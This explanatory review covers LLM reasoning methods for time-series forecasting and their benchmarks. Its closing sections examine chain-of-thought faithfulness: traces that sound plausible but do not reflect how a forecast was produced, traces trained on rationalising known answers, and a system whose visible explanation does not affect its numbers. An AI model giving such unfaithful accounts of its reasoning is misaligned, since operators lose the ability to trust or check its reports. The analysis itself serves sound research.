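Time-R1's training algorithm, GRIP, modifies a common method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and each answer's reward $r_i$ is compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training then makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. This suits mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but all forecasts are wrong to some degree. If every forecast in a group is poor, the least poor one still gets a positive $A_i$, so a model can learn to copy past values or predict a flat line.

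GRIP first generates more answers than it uses for training. In Zhou and colleagues' setup, the model writes 48 answers and the algorithm keeps 16. One version draws three answers at a time, keeps the best, and repeats this 16 times. The other sorts all 48 into clusters by reward and draws from across the clusters, so that some unusual low-scoring answers remain.

GRIP also gives better answers more weight:

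$$w_i = \frac{\max(r_i - \bar{r},\, 0) + \lambda}{\sum_{j}\left(\max(r_j - \bar{r},\, 0) + \lambda\right)}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps every weight above zero. Suppose four answers earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. GRPO weights each answer by 0.25, while GRIP weights them by 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the best answer counts as much as the other three together.

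Even with the weights, the least poor forecast in a group of poor ones still comes out ahead. The larger pool helps more, because 48 attempts are more likely than 16 to include a good one. In practice, GRIP with clusters learned faster than GRPO but ended only slightly ahead. Always keeping the best of three worked less well, because the model settled too early on whatever had scored highest at first.

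### How much Time-R1 gains from reasoning

Time-R1 had the lowest squared error on six of nine datasets and tied for the lowest on a seventh. Most of the margins were small. It beat the best rival by 2% on ETTh1 and Wind, and by less than 1% on ETTm2 and on air quality in Shunyi. But its mean absolute error in Shunyi was 46.5, compared with 40.3 for the best numerical models.

The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1 without further training, and its errors were much higher than in the TimeReasoner study. PatchTST's errors were nearly the same in both studies, so the test data were probably similar.

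| Dataset | PatchTST, both studies | DeepSeek-R1 as TimeReasoner | DeepSeek-R1 in the Time-R1 study | Time-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 9.24 and 9.30 | 5.45 | 6.71 | 5.88 |
| ETTh2 | 10.95 and 10.97 | 8.60 | 11.38 | 8.71 |
| Air quality, Wanliu | 12,529 and 12,437 | 11,306 | 29,653 | 13,033 |
| Air quality, Shunyi | 16,747 and 16,693 | 12,875 | 30,781 | 16,151 |
| Wind | 2,014 and 2,025 | 1,557 | 4,047 | 1,354 |

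Both studies come from the same research group, yet DeepSeek-R1's error on Wind was 2.6 times as high in one as in the other, presumably because of the prompt and the settings. The conclusion about training therefore depends on which DeepSeek-R1 figures are used. Time-R1 has lower error than DeepSeek-R1 on every dataset using the figures from its own study, but higher error on four of nine using TimeReasoner's. Matching a far larger model on about half the datasets is still useful, but a single prompt is a poor measure of what an LLM not trained for forecasting can do.

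To see what each part of the training contributed, Zhou and colleagues removed the parts one at a time.

| Version | ETTh1 | ETTm2 | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Time-R1 | 5.88 | 5.67 | 1,354 |
| Trained to answer without reasoning | 6.06 | 5.91 | 1,447 |
| No supervised fine-tuning | 6.36 | 6.37 | 1,633 |
| No reward for peaks and troughs | 7.86 | 8.59 | 2,316 |
| No timestamps in the prompt | 9.91 | 8.75 | 2,816 |
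| No squared-error reward | 10.09 | 9.74 | 2,749 |
| No reinforcement learning | 13.22 | 12.59 | 3,424 |
| Best rival method | 6.01 | 5.67 | 1,381 |

Removing reinforcement learning more than doubled the error. The model that only imitated DeepSeek-R1's rewritten traces had about twice the error of DeepSeek-R1 itself on ETTh1. One explanation is that the writer of those traces already had the answer and argued towards it, so a model can learn to imitate the style without learning to find the answer.

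Removing the reasoning mattered far less. A version trained with reinforcement learning to give the numbers directly had only 3 to 7% more error than the full model. This is the most direct test of the study's main idea, because the two versions share the same base model and data. It suggests that most of Time-R1's accuracy comes from practising forecasts with feedback, and only a little from the written steps. The steps still changed the ranking, since without them the model would have had more error than the best rival on all three datasets.

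### A comparison of fast and slow strategies

Time-R1 is a single small model, but *Evaluating System 1 vs. 2 Reasoning Approaches for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning strategies across three families of LLM. The study used one model from each family that answers directly and one trained to reason at length: GPT-4o and o1-mini from OpenAI, two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. It also tested the direct models with three prompting strategies.

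- Chain of thought: the model writes out steps before the forecast.
- Self-consistency: the model makes several attempts in parallel, and the most consistent result becomes the forecast.
- Self-correction: the model criticises its forecast and revises it.

The models forecast the next three or six months of weekly and monthly series from eight fields, including farming, energy, flu and road traffic, with and without text summaries of related web pages. The researchers used only forecast periods after October 2023, which they give as the models' knowledge cutoff, so that the models couldn't recall the outcomes. That date is right for the OpenAI models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 also trained on later data, so they may have seen some of the outcomes.

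Each strategy had 96 chances to beat the direct answer of the same family. The table adds up the wins that the researchers counted.

| Strategy | Numbers only (of 48) | Numbers and text (of 48) | Total (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 21 | 23 | 44 |
| Self-consistency | 30 | 32 | 62 |
| Self-correction | 19 | 27 | 46 |
| Reasoning model | 18 | 13 | 31 |

Prompting a model to reason step by step beat direct forecasting slightly less than half the time, and reasoning models beat direct models only a third of the time. Self-consistency was the only strategy that clearly helped. Liu and colleagues suggest that it works because good forecasting means considering several possible futures and picking the most likely one.

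A simpler explanation is that combining several attempts reduces noise. Suppose three attempts at the town's Wednesday give 52, 56 and 104. The median is 56, so the attempt that didn't account for the holiday doesn't distort the result. This works for any forecaster with some randomness in its output, as the researchers showed with Chronos and Moirai, which write no reasoning. Taking the median of many forecasts cut squared error by 20 to 50% compared with a single forecast, and most of the gain came within the first 32 forecasts.

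Counting wins also doesn't show how large the losses were. On one energy series with text, self-consistency raised GPT-4o's error from 0.37 to 33.7, and on one traffic series it raised DeepSeek-V3's from 0.41 to 94.3. Each figure is an average of only three runs, which often differed widely.

Of the three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 won 18 of its 32 comparisons, the reasoning version of Gemini won 8, and o1-mini won 5. In 2025, Liu and colleagues credited DeepSeek-R1's success to GRPO, which rewards only the outcome and leaves the model free to reason in any way. But DeepSeek-R1 also had a weaker opponent in DeepSeek-V3. On six-month forecasts from numbers alone, it beat DeepSeek-V3 on six of eight datasets but GPT-4o's direct answers on only four. *Evaluating System 1 vs. 2 Reasoning Approaches for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* acknowledges in the abstract of its 2026 ICML version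 that differences between model families and their training data could explain the result.

The 2026 abstract also reports that, in models that let users set the reasoning effort, low to moderate effort often gave the best trade-off. This agrees with the TimeReasoner study, in which the longest reasoning traces gave poor results.

Liu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that reasoning helps more when text accompanies the numbers. With text, self-correction improved from 19 wins to 27, but the difference was only two wins for chain of thought and self-consistency, and the reasoning models did worse. The conclusion is still plausible, since text gives a model something to reason about.

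### How TFRBench builds its reference traces

The comparison of strategies scores only the numerical forecasts. TFRBench, the Google benchmark from Ahamed and colleagues, also scores the reasons a model gives. This requires good reasons to compare them with, which datasets of past measurements don't include. The researchers therefore built a system of five agents to write reference traces. Each agent is Gemini 2.5 Pro with different instructions.

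1. The search agent looks on the web for events that could have affected the series, both during the history and during the horizon.
2. The reasoning agent lists its assumptions about the series, and the search agent checks them against web sources.
3. The reasoning agent writes several traces in parallel, covering the trend, the seasonality and the effects of events.
4. The forecasting agent turns each trace into numbers, using the history but not the true outcome.
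5. The verification agent scores how well the numbers match the trace, from 1 to 5, and the system compares the forecast with the true outcome. If the best forecast has a MASE of 1 or more, the verification agent writes feedback and the process repeats, up to three times.
6. The summary agent shortens the best trace.

The ten datasets cover five fields, with two from each: solar power and electricity use; car parts and other retail sales; cloud computing workloads and web traffic; road traffic and New York taxi rides; and the share prices of Amazon and Apple. In most tasks, the model uses 96 steps of history to forecast the next 96. In the share price tasks, it uses 14 days of history to forecast the next 7, the same lengths as the town's.

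A reasoning trace entered TFRBench only if it scored at least 4 for consistency and its forecast had a MASE below 1. Of 9,819 candidate samples, 5,379 passed. Researchers later used the benchmark's traces to train STRIDE, part of the pipeline that led GIFT-Eval in September 2026.

### Why the rise from 40.2% to 56.6% is not a forecasting result

Ahamed and colleagues report that their reasoning traces made LLM forecasts much better. The LLM's MASE was below 1 on an average of 40.2% of samples when it forecast directly from the history, and 56.6% when it used the generated traces. They describe the reasoning as "causally effective".

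This comparison is unfair to the direct forecasts because the traces could draw on events from the forecast period. Some of these events, such as the town's holiday, are public in advance, but a search made afterwards would also find a storm that nobody had predicted. Ahamed and colleagues allowed this deliberately so that the reference reasons would be factually right, but they withhold future events from the models they evaluate.

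The system also used the true outcome to choose the traces. It wrote several candidates, kept the one with the smallest error, and tried again with feedback if even that one failed. If each attempt had a 40% chance of beating the baseline regardless of its reasoning, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts would succeed is $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%. Selection alone can therefore raise the success rate without any useful reasoning, though the gain would be smaller in practice because attempts by the same model resemble each other.

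The reported success rates match the share of samples that passed this filter. On solar power, 193 of 274 samples passed, or 70.4%, which is also the reported success rate with reasoning. The average pass rate across the ten datasets is 56.6%. The success rates therefore measure how often the system could find a successful trace when it could check the answer, and don't show what a model could achieve before the outcome is known.

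### Scoring the reasons

TFRBench uses another LLM, Gemini 3 Pro, to score a model's reasoning. Gemini compares each reasoning trace with the reference trace and gives it 1 to 5 points on each of four criteria. Ahamed and colleagues define the ends of the scale roughly as follows.

| Criterion | 1 point | 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Domain relevance | Wrong terms and senseless logic | Expert terms and the same logic as the reference |
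| Forecasting correctness | Misses the trend or the seasonality completely | Captures the trend, the seasonality and the turning points |
| Event relevance | Mentions events that never happened | Explains an event's effect accurately and in detail |
| Logic-to-number consistency | The text and the numbers are opposites | The numbers translate the text precisely |

Gemini 3 Pro's own reasoning traces on solar power scored 4.9 for consistency and 4.7 for domain relevance, but only 3.2 for forecasting correctness and 2.5 for event relevance. The explanations sounded expert and the forecasts matched them, but the explanations were often wrong about what would happen. An operator who checked only whether the explanation matched the forecast would miss these errors.

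A model can lose points on the event scores for leaving out events it could not have known about, because the reference traces include events from the forecast period.

Gemini 3 Pro also judged its own traces, which could bias the scores in its favour. The researchers checked the scores against those of an independent judge (rank correlation 0.84) and human experts (correlation 0.70). The judge therefore seems reasonably reliable overall, although neither correlation rules out a small advantage for one model.

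Ahamed and colleagues call reasoning quality "a reliable driver" of accuracy because better reasoning scores went with lower forecast error (MASE). Part of this correlation is built into the scoring, since one of the four criteria is whether the reasoning trace gets the trend and shape of the series right. The comparison also includes older, generally weaker models. The researchers acknowledge that general ability improves both measures, and the correlation can't separate the effect of general ability from that of reasoning.

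### When reasoning helps and when it produces narrative bias

The fairer test in *TFRBench* gives each model only the history and compares different instructions. In the direct setting, the model outputs numbers. In the reasoning setting, it first writes about trends, seasonality and related variables. Another setting adds past news and holidays, and the model predicts coming events before it forecasts.

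Written reasoning helped on series with strong patterns. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's forecast error (MASE) from 1.037 to 0.834 on solar power and from 0.821 to 0.672 on car parts. On Amazon's share price, it raised the error from 0.715 to 1.114. Ahamed and colleagues call this "narrative bias", in which the model generates a causal story for movements that are mostly noise, and the story makes the forecast worse.

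Simple arithmetic shows why a story is costly here. Suppose a price moves tomorrow by a random amount with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. A forecaster that repeats today's price has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$. Another reads a convincing story into the last two weeks and predicts a move of $d$. If the story has nothing to do with tomorrow's movement, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + d^2$$

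The story can only add error, and it adds more when it predicts a larger move. If the typical daily movement is 2, predicting a move of 2 instead of no change doubles the expected squared error from 4 to 8. The business planners who adjusted forecasts without new information made the same mistake.

Event forecasts gave similarly mixed results. They cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's MASE on electricity use from 2.853 to 1.327, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's on road traffic from 1.431 to 1.285. Holidays and weather affect both series in familiar ways. On cloud computing workloads, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5's MASE rose from 1.123 to 5.460. Processes inside the data centre drive these workloads, so outside news gave the model material for an explanation but little that could improve its forecast. The judge's scores fell as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5's consistency score on these workloads dropped from 2.5 to 1.5, which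 means that its forecasts followed its own reasoning less closely.

A model also needs to predict how a real event will affect the series. With event forecasts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.3 out of 5 for event relevance on Apple's share price, compared with 2.4 on solar power. Companies report results on known dates, so these events are easy to find. But the date of an earnings report doesn't indicate whether the price will rise or fall, whereas a public holiday nearly always lowers demand from offices.

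So reasoning is most likely to help when a series has a clear pattern or a coming event has a familiar effect, and most likely to produce narrative bias when the movements are close to random or the model has no information about their causes. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the reasoning models in *TFRBench* ran with default settings and may have reasoned internally even when the prompt asked only for numbers. If so, the comparison measures the effect of asking for a written analysis, which could be smaller than the effect of reasoning itself. The main models also date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognising when there is nothing to explain.

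Even on solar power, where reasoning cut Gemini 3 Pro's error by 20%, TimesFM-2.5 had a lower error without writing out any reasoning (a MASE of 0.732, compared with 0.834 for Gemini). Much of Gemini's reasoning described daily and seasonal patterns that a numerical model already extends more accurately.

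## Language models that reason while a numerical model forecasts

In several systems from 2026, an LLM reasons about text such as a weather report, and a numerical model produces some or all of the forecast. The systems differ in what the LLM passes on, and so in how much of the forecast comes from the LLM's reasoning.

### Why researchers divide the work

LLMs handle long series poorly when they have to read and write them as text. In one test in *TimeOmni-o1*, a forecaster receives 576 values of California's electricity demand, one every five minutes, and must predict the next 288. If each digit is a token, these 864 five-digit values and their separators take more than 5,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B, an open LLM with 9 billion parameters, produced a usable forecast for only 46.2% of the test samples when it wrote the numbers as text. Most of its failures were strings of digits that never ended.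 Training on the task raised the share to 82.8%.

Chronos-2 doesn't have this trouble with numbers, but it can't take text as input. DoubleCast had already fed text into the first version of Chronos, but without generating any reasoning about the text.

### How TimeOmni-o1 makes a forecast

TimeOmni-o1 connects Chronos-2 and Qwen3.5-9B in both directions.

1. Chronos-2 cuts the series into patches and turns each patch into a vector.
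2. A small network compresses these vectors into at most 200, adds the scale of the series, and passes them to the LLM, which reads them as if they were words. A heart recording with 60,000 measurements becomes 168 vectors.
3. The LLM also reads a description of the coming event. It writes a trace that ends in an instruction, which states when the event will act, in which direction, with what shape, and how large the effect will be relative to the history.
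4. A second small network compresses the LLM's hidden states into 16 vectors.
5. Chronos-2 uses these vectors in every layer as it computes the forecast.

One training example, which is close to the town's problem, contains hourly traffic on a California freeway, with Thanksgiving in the forecast horizon. According to the example's reasoning trace, a holiday should look like a weekend, and the instruction describes a gradual rise to a midday peak far below the usual weekday peaks. For the town, a similar instruction might place Wednesday "well below the usual weekday level". It would contain no number, so Chronos-2 would still have to turn those words into a value like 52.

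The last step uses gated cross-attention, which changes the hidden states of Chronos-2:

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_\ell + \tanh(g_\ell)\cdot\text{CrossAttn}_\ell(\mathbf{h}_\ell, \mathbf{Z})$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ holds the patch vectors in layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{Z}$ holds the 16 vectors from the LLM. Cross-attention weights the vectors in $\mathbf{Z}$ by their relevance to each patch and combines them into a correction. The correction is multiplied by the gate $\tanh(g_\ell)$, a learned value between −1 and 1, before it is added to the patch vector. If one entry of a patch vector is 2.0, the correction is −0.5 and the gate is 0.76, the entry becomes 1.62. If the gate were zero in every layer, the LLM would have no effect on Chronos-2.

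The 16 vectors summarise the LLM's states over the series, the event description and the reasoning trace together. Information about the holiday can therefore reach Chronos-2 even if the reasoning trace doesn't mention it.

### How much the trace contributes

The researchers tested the system on solar power, electricity demand, traffic, finance and drought. The table gives the average CRPS over the five fields.

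| Forecaster | CRPS |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B alone, fine-tuned | 0.308 |
| Seasonal naive forecast | 0.267 |
| Chronos-2 alone, not fine-tuned | 0.172 |
| Chronos-2 alone, fine-tuned | 0.129 |
| TimeOmni-o1 | 0.116 |

The researchers penalize the LLM for unusable output by dividing its error by the share of its forecasts that are usable. Without this penalty, it scores 0.238, still far worse than Chronos-2.

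Training TimeOmni-o1 without reasoning traces worsens its CRPS by about 6%, to roughly 0.123. The full system reaches 0.116, an improvement of 0.056 over the original Chronos-2's 0.172. By this measure, TimeOmni-o1 is mostly a pattern recogniser, because about three quarters of that improvement comes from fine-tuning Chronos-2 on numbers alone. Access to the text contributes about an eighth, and so does the written reasoning.

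The gain from adding an LLM also depends on the numerical model. Adding one to TimesFM-3 instead of Chronos-2 reduced CRPS only from 0.136 to 0.131.

The effect can be large on individual days. In one German solar power series, output had peaked at about 2,500 to 2,700 megawatts on three days in a row, and the weather report for the fourth day mentioned clouds and late showers. The actual peak was 1,090 megawatts. TimeOmni-o1 predicted 1,144, and the version trained without traces also used the report but went too low, at 820. Fine-tuned Chronos-2 predicted 2,384. TimeReasoner's trace mentioned the rain but then included the conclusion that "the average is fine", and its forecast peaked at 2,581.

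Reasoning traces helped more clearly with questions about a series than with forecasts. When asked how many sharp drops a record of soil nutrients contained, TimeOmni-o1 listed three and answered correctly, while the version without traces answered two. Traces raised scores in nine of 12 fields and lowered them in the other three, where the questions needed only a single judgement.

### Changing the instruction

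To check whether Chronos-2 follows the instruction, the researchers changed only the sentence that states the size of the effect. They used five versions, ranging from a peak at "only a small fraction" of the usual high to one "well above" it. They reran the forecast with each version and recorded the highest value in the affected period.

The peak was higher with the largest stated size than with the smallest in 97.0% of test samples, compared with 50% by chance. The average rank correlation between the five stated sizes and the five peaks was 0.74, compared with zero by chance. Chronos-2 therefore responds to the instruction, but a correlation of 0.74 means that the peaks for neighbouring steps, such as "well below" and "moderately below", were often in the wrong order.

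The edited instructions in this test came from the dataset's annotations, not from the LLM's own output, and the researchers changed only one sentence, so the result doesn't show whether the reasoning before the instruction matters. The test also measures only the order of the peaks, not their size. If "well below the usual level" lowered the town's forecast from 108 to 107, that would still count as a success.

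Another test suggests that the forecasts match the reasoning text only loosely. GPT-5.4 rated how well each forecast agreed with the model's own trace on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means the general direction is right but a detail is clearly wrong. The average was 3.26, compared with 2.53 when forecasts were paired with traces from different samples.

For questions about a series, the traces supported the model's correct answers better than its wrong ones (4.90 compared with 4.43). The researchers interpret this as a sign that the answers depend on the traces. But a hard question could produce both a muddled trace and a wrong answer, so this is weaker evidence than the edit test.

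### Training traces written with the future in view

Another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the training traces for all 5,067 forecasting samples with access to the true future values. Its prompt included instructions to reason only from the history and the event and never to quote a future value. Reviewers passed 97.7% of the 280 traces they checked. But access to the future values could still have biased the reasoning towards them, a risk that also applies to Time-R1's training traces.

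In one finance sample, a Dallas company announced a cash payment to its investors, and its unit price rose over the next 75 minutes. Claude wrote in the trace that a payment is good news, so the price should rise. If the price had fallen, Claude could have written instead that investors had hoped for more. Training on thousands of such explanations could teach a model that company news reliably predicts prices, which is how narrative bias starts. TimeOmni-o1 nevertheless had a lower error than fine-tuned Chronos-2 on finance (0.022 compared with 0.025), so the traces don't seem to have done much harm there.

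TimeOmni-o1 also did better than all the numerical and multimodal forecasters listed on the Context is Key benchmark, without training on it. Much larger LLMs with a plain prompt, such as Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, can still beat it. The researchers suggest that the histories in that benchmark are short enough to read as text, which gives an advantage to models that are better at reading text.

### STRIDE and the reasoning that users see

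Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, reduce the link between the two models to a single vector. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working in a system like the one behind TFRBench, first writes reference traces with access to the true future and to news of events. Gemma-3-4B, a small LLM, then learns to write similar traces from the history alone. STRIDE averages the small model's hidden states $H_1, \dots, H_L$ and converts the result to the format that the numerical model uses:

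$$e_R = \left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} H_l\right) W_{\text{proj}}$$

Chronos-2 receives $e_R$ in front of the patches, as if it were another patch. Averaging probably loses information. Replacing TimeOmni-o1's second compression network with a simple average raised CRPS from 0.116 to 0.126 and removed most of the LLM's contribution.

On GIFT-Eval, STRIDE lowered Chronos-2's MASE from 0.698 to 0.674 and its CRPS from 0.485 to 0.454. Ahamed and colleagues attribute the gain to reasoning that chooses between possible futures. Suppose a forecaster considers 104 and 52 equally likely values for the town's Wednesday. Predicting the average, 78, misses by 26 either way, for a squared error of 676. Reasoning that picks the right value eliminates this error, but picking the wrong one misses by 52, for a squared error of 2,704. Committing to one value therefore lowers the average squared error only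 if the reasoning is right more than 75% of the time. Their proof that reasoning reduces uncertainty assumes that the reasoning picks correctly.

They also tested whether the content of the reasoning matters. In the table, "shuffled" means the model trained on traces from other samples, and "description" means a short label, such as the field and sampling rate, replaced the reasoning. The figures are MASE.

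| Dataset | Chronos-2, fine-tuned | Shuffled | Description | STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power, weekly | 0.996 | 0.985 | 1.270 | 0.315 |
| Cloud computing | 0.523 | 0.431 | 0.506 | 0.429 |
| Air quality | 1.045 | 0.832 | 1.093 | 0.721 |
| US births | 0.631 | 0.834 | 0.525 | 0.627 |
| Retail sales | 0.743 | 0.816 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

The right reasoning clearly helped on solar power and air quality. On cloud computing, shuffled traces did almost as well, and on births the description did better. The solar result is surprisingly good for a system that has no information about the future. When forecasting, STRIDE uses a large LLM to write a first draft of the reasoning, and that LLM may have been trained on these public data.

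The text that STRIDE shows its users has no influence on the forecast. The vector comes from the small LLM's states while it reads the prompt, which includes the large LLM's draft. The small LLM writes the visible explanation at the same time as Chronos-2 computes the numbers. Both depend on the same prompt, so they will often agree, but a mistake in the explanation would not change the forecast.

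### Deciding whether to revise a forecast

In *Learning Evidence-Grounded Reasoning for Context-Aware Time Series Forecasting*, Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an LLM to adjust another model's forecast, as business planners do. Their system, CastReasoner, gives Qwen3.5-9B the history, the covariates, background knowledge and a forecast from Chronos-2. The LLM lists the evidence about the coming period and compares it with the forecast. It then decides whether to retain the forecast, revise part of it, or reconstruct it from scratch, and writes out all the final numbers.

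In a bike rental example, Chronos-2 predicted the usual commuting peaks for a public holiday. CastReasoner discarded that forecast and built a new one from weekend patterns and the weather, with lower demand in the morning and a broad peak during the day.

The training rewards overall accuracy and also the placement of revisions. Leaving out some limits on extreme values, the reward for placement is

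$$r_{\text{interval}} = 0.2\sum_k w_k \Delta_k - 0.1\,D$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the reduction in error within the $k$-th period that the evidence affects, $w_k$ is that period's share of all the affected steps, and $D$ is any increase in error elsewhere. For the town, lowering Wednesday's forecast to 52 earns a reward. Lowering Tuesday and Thursday as well, a mistake DoubleCast might make, reduces it. Without this reward, errors rose by 5 to 13% on the three datasets in the test.

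CastReasoner also learned some of the restraint that the manufacturers' planners lacked. It left 78.8% of forecasts unchanged in cases where other LLMs judged that there was no relevant evidence. It revised 65.9% where they judged that the evidence covered part of the horizon, and reconstructed 42.1% where it covered nearly all of it. Those LLMs had also written the training examples, so they and CastReasoner may use the same criteria for relevance.

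The model had the lowest error of 15 forecasters on all eight datasets. Gao and colleagues then removed the written reasoning from a smaller version of the model without changing its other inputs. The table gives average absolute errors, scaled by how much each series varies.

| Dataset | Chronos-2's forecast | CastReasoner, no trace | CastReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | 0.262 | 0.233 | 0.212 |
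| Wind power | 0.711 | 0.453 | 0.439 |
| Air quality | 0.181 | 0.143 | 0.132 |

Without a reasoning trace, the model still achieved 58% of its improvement on electricity demand, 77% on air quality and 95% on wind power. It had trained on earlier parts of the same series, and seems to have learned to convert wind speeds and a draft forecast directly into a better forecast, which is pattern recognition. Forecasts were 8 to 26% worse with traces that contained deliberate errors than with the original traces, so the model does use the trace, even where writing one improves the forecast only slightly.

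### Programs built from forecasting tools

*TS-Reasoner* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the LLM almost completely away from the numbers. GPT-4o turns a request in ordinary language into a short program, using a set of 57 operators including forecasting models, statistical functions and data services. A separate executor runs the program. If the program fails, GPT-4o gets the error message and tries again.

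One task is to forecast 18 minutes of electricity demand, with the variation in demand limited to 2,172.70 megawatts. The program fetches past and future temperatures, joins them to the demand series, and forecasts with the foundation model TimeGPT. It then applies a function that an LLM wrote for this task, which adjusts the forecast to meet the limit.

A task counts as a success if the output has the right form, respects the limit and isn't wildly inaccurate. On tasks without covariates, TS-Reasoner succeeded 92.5% of the time, with an average error of 10.3% on the successful tasks. GPT-4o writing its own code succeeded 73.8% of the time, with an average error of 22.2%. ARIMA succeeded 96.3% of the time, but its average error was 15.2%.

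Ye and colleagues removed two of the operators to see what each contributed. Without the custom function, the success rate fell to 65.0% while the error hardly changed. Without the data service, the error rose to 15.0%, about the same as ARIMA's. The full system was therefore more accurate than ARIMA because of one inference, that temperature affects electricity demand. This inference was easy because the request includes an instruction to think about relevant covariates and the prompt contains solved examples. If the service returns recorded temperatures for past dates, the system also had better information than any real forecaster would have.

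Reasoning and pattern recognition are easiest to tell apart in this design. An operator can read the program and see that it fetched the temperature and called TimeGPT, but cannot see how TimeGPT turned the temperature into a forecast.

### AlphaCast and the value of a second look

TS-Reasoner retries programs that fail. *AlphaCast* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also has an LLM review forecasts that look complete. GPT-5 fills three roles: an Investigator that gathers information, a Generator that adjusts a starting forecast, and a Reflector that checks the result and can send it back at most twice. The Reflector never sees the true outcome, whereas the system that built TFRBench's reference traces did.

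Numerical models produce the starting forecast. AlphaCast groups past stretches of the series by shape and records which model forecast each one best. It then finds the group closest to the current history and averages the models' forecasts, weighting each model by how often it was best in that group. If PatchTST was best on six of ten similar cases and iTransformer on four, the starting forecast is 60% PatchTST and 40% iTransformer. The Generator also receives the most similar past stretch and what followed it, found by the same lookup that context parroting uses.

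The table shows mean squared errors on eight datasets, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Starting forecast | Adjusted, no review | Adjusted and reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity price, PJM (US) | 28.99 | 25.87 | 25.15 |
| Electricity price, Belgium | 606.53 | 551.30 | 536.45 |
| Electricity price, France | 797.26 | 741.35 | 721.02 |
| Electricity price, Germany | 219.87 | 235.56 | 193.83 |
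| Solar power | 17.96 | 40.18 | 13.29 |
| ETT, hourly | 7.94 | 10.95 | 7.64 |
| ETT, every 15 minutes | 2.44 | 4.01 | 2.41 |
| River flow | 5.42 | 6.02 | 4.77 |

Without the Reflector, GPT-5's adjustments made the forecast worse on five of the eight datasets, and on solar power they more than doubled the error. With it, the final forecast beat the starting one on all eight, by 1 to 4% on ETT and by about 10 to 26% on the others. On five datasets, the starting forecast has exactly the same errors as a single neural model in the main comparison, so the averaging probably added nothing there. Most of the accuracy on ETT therefore comes from TimesNet, an ordinary neural forecaster.

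In one river flow example, the review corrected the timing of the peaks. The starting forecast followed the general trend but underestimated the peaks after rain. The Generator raised the flow around the wettest periods, which put some peaks at almost the same time as the rain. The Reflector moved them later, because water takes time to reach the river. Zhang and colleagues had stored that rule in the system's knowledge base, so GPT-5 didn't have to discover it, only notice that it applied. Older rule-based systems left that judgement to fixed conditions and a human analyst.

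## Whether the written reasoning explains the forecast

Developers' tests of systems such as Time-R1 and CastReasoner have measured how much accuracy the written reasoning adds, but an operator who reads that reasoning usually wants to know how the model produced the forecast. The argument that an LLM explains its own forecasts assumes that the written reasoning describes the process that produced them. A forecast can be accurate even when the reasoning does not describe that process.

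### Plausible, faithful and true

In 2020, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished plausible explanations, which convince a reader, from faithful ones, which reflect the factors that influenced the prediction.

Suppose a model forecasts 52 for the town's holiday and writes that offices will close, so demand should match last Sunday's 52. The model could instead have copied 52 from the end of the prompt, since LLMs often repeat recent values. It could also have copied the number from a solved example or remembered it from the town's published records. In any of these cases, every statement in the trace would still be correct, but the trace would give the wrong explanation for the forecast.

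A faithful trace can also be wrong about the world. If the network applied the Sunday rule, but the offices stayed open and a storm cut the power, the trace accurately describes how the network made its forecast but is wrong about what happened in the town.

| What happened | Plausible | Faithful | True of the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network used the holiday, and offices closed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
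| The network copied the last number, and offices closed | Yes | No | Yes |
| The network used the holiday, but a storm caused the drop | Yes | Yes | No |
| The network used a superstition about the date and wrote it down | No | Yes | No |

The judge in TFRBench checks a reasoning trace against a reference and against the forecast, so it can't distinguish the first two rows. Training on traces written after the answer was known doesn't help either, because it rewards a model for producing convincing reasoning for a number.

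### Four kinds of test

Nobody can look up the true reasons for an LLM's forecast, so *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) treats all current measures of faithfulness as proxies. Most of these measures change something and check whether the output responds as the written reasoning implies it should.

| Test | Example for the town | Expected result if the trace is faithful |
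|---|---|---|
| Edit the trace | Replace "like a Sunday" with "like a Saturday" | The forecast rises from 52 to 62 |
| Change the evidence | Delete the notice about the holiday | The forecast returns to about 104 or 108, and the trace no longer mentions a holiday |
| Remove the series | Keep only the notice | The model can no longer arrive at 52 |
| Read the internal states | Estimate the forecast from the hidden states before the trace begins | The states don't yet determine 52 |

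The right change to the history can separate two explanations that give the same forecast. If researchers remove the final Sunday, the history ends on Saturday with 62. A model that uses a past Sunday now has only week 1's 50, while a model that copies the last number forecasts 62.

Each test covers only part of the path from input to forecast. In *TimeOmni-o1*, for example, editing the stated size of an effect showed that the numerical model responds to the instruction, but not that the LLM's earlier reasoning produced the instruction.

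### Six changes to the series

The most thorough set of such tests on time series comes from Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* They studied four LLMs specialised in questions about time series, all built on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. TimeOmni-1 and Time-MQA read the series as text, ChatTS uses a separate network to encode it, and TimeOmni-VL receives it as an image. (TimeOmni-1 writes its own forecasts, unlike TimeOmni-o1, which relies on Chronos-2.)

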